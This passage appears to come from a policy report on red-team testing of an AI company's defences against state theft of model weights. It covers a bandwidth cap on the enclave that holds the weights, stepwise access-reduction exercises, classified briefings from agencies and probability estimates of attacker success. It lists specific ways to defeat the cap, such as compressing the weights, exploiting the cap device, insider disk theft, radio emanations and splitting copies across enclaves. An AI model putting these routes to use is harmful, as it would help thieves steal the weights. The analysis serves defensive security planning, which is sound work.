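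The 23-day figure doesn't depend on how an attacker got in. A zero-day in the login system or an implant in a router would only give the testers control they already have, and neither would speed up the connection, so the agency can leave both out of the test without weakening this result. But a secret tool that defeats the cap would invalidate the result. With an exploit that raised the speed to 100 MB per second, an attacker could copy the file out in under six hours.

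| Secret capability | Do the 23 days still hold? |
|---|---|
| Zero-day in the login system | Yes, it gives only access that the testers already have |
| Implant in a router on the main network | Yes, the file still has to leave the enclave through the cap |
| Exploit that runs code inside the enclave | No, the thief could compress the weights first; at a quarter of the size they take about six days |
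| Exploit for the device that enforces the cap | No, the file could leave within hours |
| Recruited employee who handles the enclave's encrypted disks | No, one disk may hold the whole file, though the thief also needs the key |
| Receiver that picks up radio signals from the chips | No, it doesn't use the connection, though it may be slower |

The draft allows several enclaves at different sites, so a company could also defeat its own cap by storing the same weights in more than one. If four enclaves hold the same weights, testers who control the main network can take a different quarter from each, which cuts the time needed from 23 days to about six.

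The testers' other findings depend more on their skill. If they search for another way out and don't find one, a better team still might. The 23 days depend only on the cap working, so the agency's secret capabilities would be most useful for attacking the device that enforces the cap. The agency could try the attack on a replica in a government laboratory.

### Taking access away in rounds

In the example, the referees granted control of the whole main network. They could have granted more or less, and one test wouldn't show how much access the defences can withstand. To find out, the referees could use the method Banerjee and Aarne propose for sabotage exercises, which starts with the greatest access and reduces it in each round.

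In the first round, the testers might control the enclave and know where every alarm is. In the second, they would control the main network; in the third, they would have one administrator's login; and in the fourth, an ordinary employee's. If the defenders first stop them in the third round, the company has some evidence that it can withstand one rogue administrator, but it knows it can't withstand an attacker who controls its main network.

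European testers work in the opposite order, starting with little access and getting help when they are stuck. That order tests the outer defences properly, but the testers may run out of time before they reach the inner ones. Starting with the most access ensures that testers examine the defences closest to the weights, and the company would have to rely on those defences against a state with secret tools. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* similarly recommends simulating highly privileged insiders, because firms may have fewer defences inside the network than at its edge.

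One weakness of this method is that testers still know what they learned with a login after referees take it away. By the fourth round, they know the network far better than an outsider with an ordinary login would. Using a new team for the later rounds would solve this but cost more. The method is also slow, since running one round in each of Nevo's quarterly exercises would take a year. A company with seven levels of access could start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes three rounds instead of up to seven. But then a single lucky result could send the search in the wrong direction.

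Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share anonymised lessons with the other participating companies. They also propose starting with only one or two companies, so in the first year participants could probably guess whose lessons they were reading.

### Demonstrations, briefings and verdicts

A company that grants testers access doesn't learn whether the agency could have gained that access on its own. An agency willing to say more could admit a few company employees with security clearances to the compartment that protects the tool. They might watch the agency use it, or only hear a description of it. Or the agency could admit no one and tell the company only whether the tool would have succeeded.

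A demonstration is the most useful of these. The agency uses the tool on the company's own equipment or on a replica, and the cleared employees see which alarms failed to go off, how long the attack took and what traces it left. They can then improve the monitoring as well as fix the flaw, if they can give their colleagues a plausible reason for the changes. After a briefing, they know which component is weak and can isolate or replace it, but they can only guess whether their monitoring would have caught the intruder.

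A company can't tell from a yes-or-no answer what to repair, but the answer can still help with an expensive decision, such as whether to put a second encryptor on a link between two sites. The company describes the change, and the agency says whether its tool would still work. The agency has to limit how many of these answers it gives, because a company could find one weak component among 1,000 with ten questions. It would ask whether the tool would still work if the company replaced half of the components, then half of the suspect half, and so on.

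| Variant | What the company can repair | What the agency risks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The flaw, and the alarms that missed the attack | Traces of the tool, and a leak by anyone who saw it |
| Briefing | The weak component, but not the alarms with any confidence | A leak by anyone who heard the description |
| Verdict | Nothing specific, though it can add general barriers | Very little, if the company can ask only a few questions |

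Gekker and colleagues recommend cleared assessors and different levels of disclosure to protect a company's secrets from its auditors. The same arrangements could protect an agency's secrets from the company.

### Should the company believe the agency?

After a briefing or a verdict, the company has to take the agency's word that the tool exists and works. Officials who want a bigger budget or stricter rules for developers might exaggerate what they can do. Others might understate it to protect a tool they are using abroad against the same product.

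Understatement is probably the more dangerous of the two. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that the agency could reach its weights, and the agency says it couldn't. If an agency that could succeed would deny it 40% of the time, the chance that it could succeed is still

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 0.62, or 62%.

Exaggeration misleads the company less in this example. Suppose the agency always says it could succeed when it could, but also says so half of the time when it couldn't. Its claim then raises the chance that it could succeed from 80% to 89%, whereas an honest agency's claim would raise it to 100%. The main harm is that the company may spend money on defences it doesn't need.

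For many capabilities, the company doesn't need proof. It should assume that a foreign service has a zero-day for its software, whatever the NSA says about its own zero-days. The company can reasonably ask for better evidence when the claim is unusual and the repair is expensive. For example, if the agency says it can read data through a shielded wall, the company may have to rebuild the wall.

An independent panel could supply that evidence. Its members would have clearances but work for neither side, and might include retired intelligence specialists and scientists from national laboratories. They would watch the tool work in a closed laboratory, then tell the company only whether the agency's claim was fair. European tests already have this kind of third party, since the financial authority has to agree to each leg-up. Gekker and colleagues also propose rotating assessors and keeping auditing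 separate from advice, so that assessors don't become too close to the people they assess. The panel would need similar rules, because retired officials may still be loyal to their old agency. Each member would also add to the risk of a leak.

The panel would be better at catching an agency that exaggerates its capabilities than one that understates them. An agency can prove that it has a tool by showing it, but to prove that it has none it would have to show the panel everything it has, which it would surely refuse to do. The company's best protection is therefore to give testers the access the tool would provide, even if the panel finds that the agency lacks it, so that the test result holds either way.

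### The alarms that a grant skips

A grant also skips steps at which the defenders might have caught the intruder. Suppose a real attacker needs five steps to gain control of the main network, and the defenders have a 15% chance of stopping him at each one. His chance of getting through all five is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. If testers who start with that control reach the weights 60% of the time, the real attacker's overall chance is about 27%. A company that reports only the 60% makes its defences look worse than they are.

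A second team could test the skipped steps separately, with ordinary tools. If the defenders catch this team, the referees can record the detection and let the team continue. The European Commission allows something similar, called "catch-and-release", as a last resort. The company would then have estimates for each part of the attack and could multiply them, as in the example.

But it would have measured those early chances against ordinary tools, and a state may choose a secret exploit because it sets off no alarms. If the exploit also replaced all five steps with one, and the defenders had a 5% chance of noticing it, the attacker's overall chance of success would be 57%, close to the 60% from the test that started with granted access. The 27% figure is a fair estimate for an attacker with ordinary tools, but the company should plan on 60% for a state.
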